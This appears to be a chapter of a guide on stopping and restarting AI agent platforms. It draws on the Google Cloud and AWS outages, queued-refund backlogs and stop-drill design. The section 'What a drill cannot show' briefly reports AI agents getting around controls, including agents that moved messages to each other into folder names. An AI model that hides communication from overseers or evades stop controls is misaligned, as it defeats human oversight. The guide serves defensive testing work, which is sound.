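Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks them against policies and usage limits. On May 29, Google added a check to the program, with its own off switch. On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. The new check couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

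| Time after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers begin work on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They identify the cause and start preparing the off switch |
| About 25 minutes | The switch is ready |
| Within 40 minutes | The switch has reached every region, and recovery begins with the smaller ones |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public report, late because the outage also took down its status page |
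| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | The large us-central1 region recovers fully |

In us-central1, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes a program wait longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that programs don't all retry at once. Engineers limited how many copies could start and moved some of the traffic to other databases.

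Customers then had their own backlogs. The *Incident Review* from GitLab, which hosts software projects, records the first signs of recovery at 18:55. GitLab was still working through delayed jobs at 20:00.

#### Releasing 10,000 tasks

The refund platform could overload the payment company in a similar way. Suppose a halt leaves 10,000 refunds queued and the payment company handles 50 a minute. Clearing the queue would take at least 200 minutes. If the platform releases everything at once, a shopper who asks for a refund just after the restart waits behind all 10,000.

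Timeouts make this much worse. Suppose the platform's program gives up on a request after two minutes, ignores any late answer and sends the request again, while the payment company processes every request in the order received. The payment company answers 100 requests in the first two minutes. The program then resends the other 9,900, and again every two minutes after that. After ten minutes, the payment company has handled 500 requests, only 100 of them in time, and 59,000 are waiting. Unless the requests carry idempotency keys, many customers will eventually receive more than one refund.

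Releasing queued refunds at a limited rate avoids this. If new refunds arrive at 10 a minute and staff reserve another 10 a minute for retries, the remaining 30 a minute can go to the queue.

> time to clear = queued tasks ÷ (capacity − new work − spare capacity)
> = 10,000 ÷ (50 − 10 − 10) = 333 minutes

Clearing the queue takes about five and a half hours. A slow start adds little time and limits the damage if the fault is still there. If the platform releases five tasks a minute for the first 20 minutes, only 100 old refunds go out in that time, or $6,000 at $60 each, out of a total of $600,000. The whole queue then takes 350 minutes, 17 more than without the slow start.

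#### Overload at AWS

A loop much like the one in the example delayed AWS's recovery from an outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that after engineers fixed the original fault at 2:25 a.m., a management program had to reconnect to so many physical servers that attempts timed out before they finished. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected computers to clear the queues. The program had reconnected to every server by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network updates followed. Service returned to normal at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the original fix.

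Elsewhere in its systems, AWS held back queued work so it could first handle requests that someone was waiting on. The refund platform could likewise handle live conversations before old tasks.

Automatic safeguards can misfire during a restart. AWS's health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, and removed working capacity when those checks failed. Engineers had to turn off the automatic removal. On the refund platform, an error-rate breaker could similarly halt shops as they return. Staff could set that breaker to alert a person instead during a restart, while keeping the automatic limits on refunds and spending.

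### Rehearsing a stop

AWS responded to the outage by building tests of the recovery procedure. A team can also rehearse its own part in a recovery. AWS's *Game day* (2020) describes an exercise in which staff simulate a failure and respond as they would to a real one. For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault tests at least monthly and game days every quarter. It also recommends writing down acceptable results, including the recovery time, before each test.

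AWS advises running fault tests outside production, the live system that serves customers. Narrow stops are a reasonable exception, because a test copy may lack the real system's slow caches, old queues and forgotten credentials. Staff can stop one run, then one low-risk tool such as stock look-ups, then one shop whose administrator has agreed. If that shop handles 30 conversations an hour, a five-minute stop delays two or three.

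A five-minute global stop would delay about 100, and a bad restart could delay many more. Staff should test the stop in a realistic copy of the system, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money, or during a brief planned window at a quiet hour.

Each drill should measure four things.

- **Time to stop:** from the order until the last action reaches an outside service, whatever the console shows.
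- **Actions that got through:** everything outside services accepted after the order.
- **Healthy work interrupted:** runs that staff had to repeat or repair, including any outside the chosen scope.
- **Time to restore:** from the order to resume until the queue and error rate are back to normal.

The first two are easy to measure if a test agent sends one numbered message per second to an address the platform owns. The last number to arrive shows when the stop took effect.

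The results below are invented. The pass marks are 15 seconds for a narrow stop, 60 seconds for a global stop, 30 minutes to restore, and no interruptions outside the scope.

| Stop | Place | Time to stop | Actions that got through | Healthy runs interrupted | Time to restore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Production | 1 second | 0 | 1 | 1 minute | Pass |
| Stock look-up tool | Production | 8 seconds | 12 | 5 | 3 minutes | Pass |
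| One shop | Production | 64 seconds | 9 | 4, including 1 at another shop | 7 minutes | Fail |
| Whole platform | Copy | 41 seconds | 85 | 310 | 95 minutes | Fail |

Here the stop for one shop was slow because one server checked for stops only once a minute. The stop also broke a run at another shop that used the same translation agent. The global stop worked quickly enough, but all the agents restarted together and overloaded the order database. A drill that ended when the agents stopped would not have revealed the overload.

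#### Stopping at the worst moment

A stop at a random moment may miss the most dangerous part of a run. In the boot sale, three of the 60 seconds fall between sending the charge and creating the order. Twenty random stops have about a 36% chance of all missing that gap.

Engineers can test a stop at an exact point in a run by replacing the AI model with a script that gives prepared replies. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* uses such scripts to interrupt a program halfway through a reply or after the second of three tool results, for example. The harness it describes passed the basic test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop. It still failed the paper's wider checklist item on stopping because it didn't meet at least one of the item's other requirements.

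### What a drill cannot show

Staff who play the intruder in a rehearsal try only the routes they have thought of. A real intruder may change the console's display, cancel the stop or use a credential that nobody has listed. AI agents may also find ways around a control. When OpenAI rebuilt its software service, agents that had once left each other messages in files began writing them in folder names. Outside testers can find more routes than a platform's own staff, but they can't show that none remain.

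A drill is also a poor test of whether staff would notice a real problem or hesitate to stop an agent, because the person on duty usually knows that it is an exercise and that a mistaken stop will do little harm. An unannounced drill is more realistic, but staff may still suspect that it is a drill.

Light traffic can make a stop look faster than it would be in an incident. In pilot runs by Zhan and colleagues, 99% of control orders took effect within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site, compared with about 2.3 seconds at the busiest site in the main runs. A drill on a small copy of the system can also miss problems. Google's restart overload occurred only in some larger regions, so a drill in a small region would probably have passed.

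Some faults appear only when particular data arrives. Google had released its new check region by region without trouble, because no policy in those two weeks triggered the faulty code. A stop drill on June 11 would also have missed the fault unless it included a policy with blank fields.
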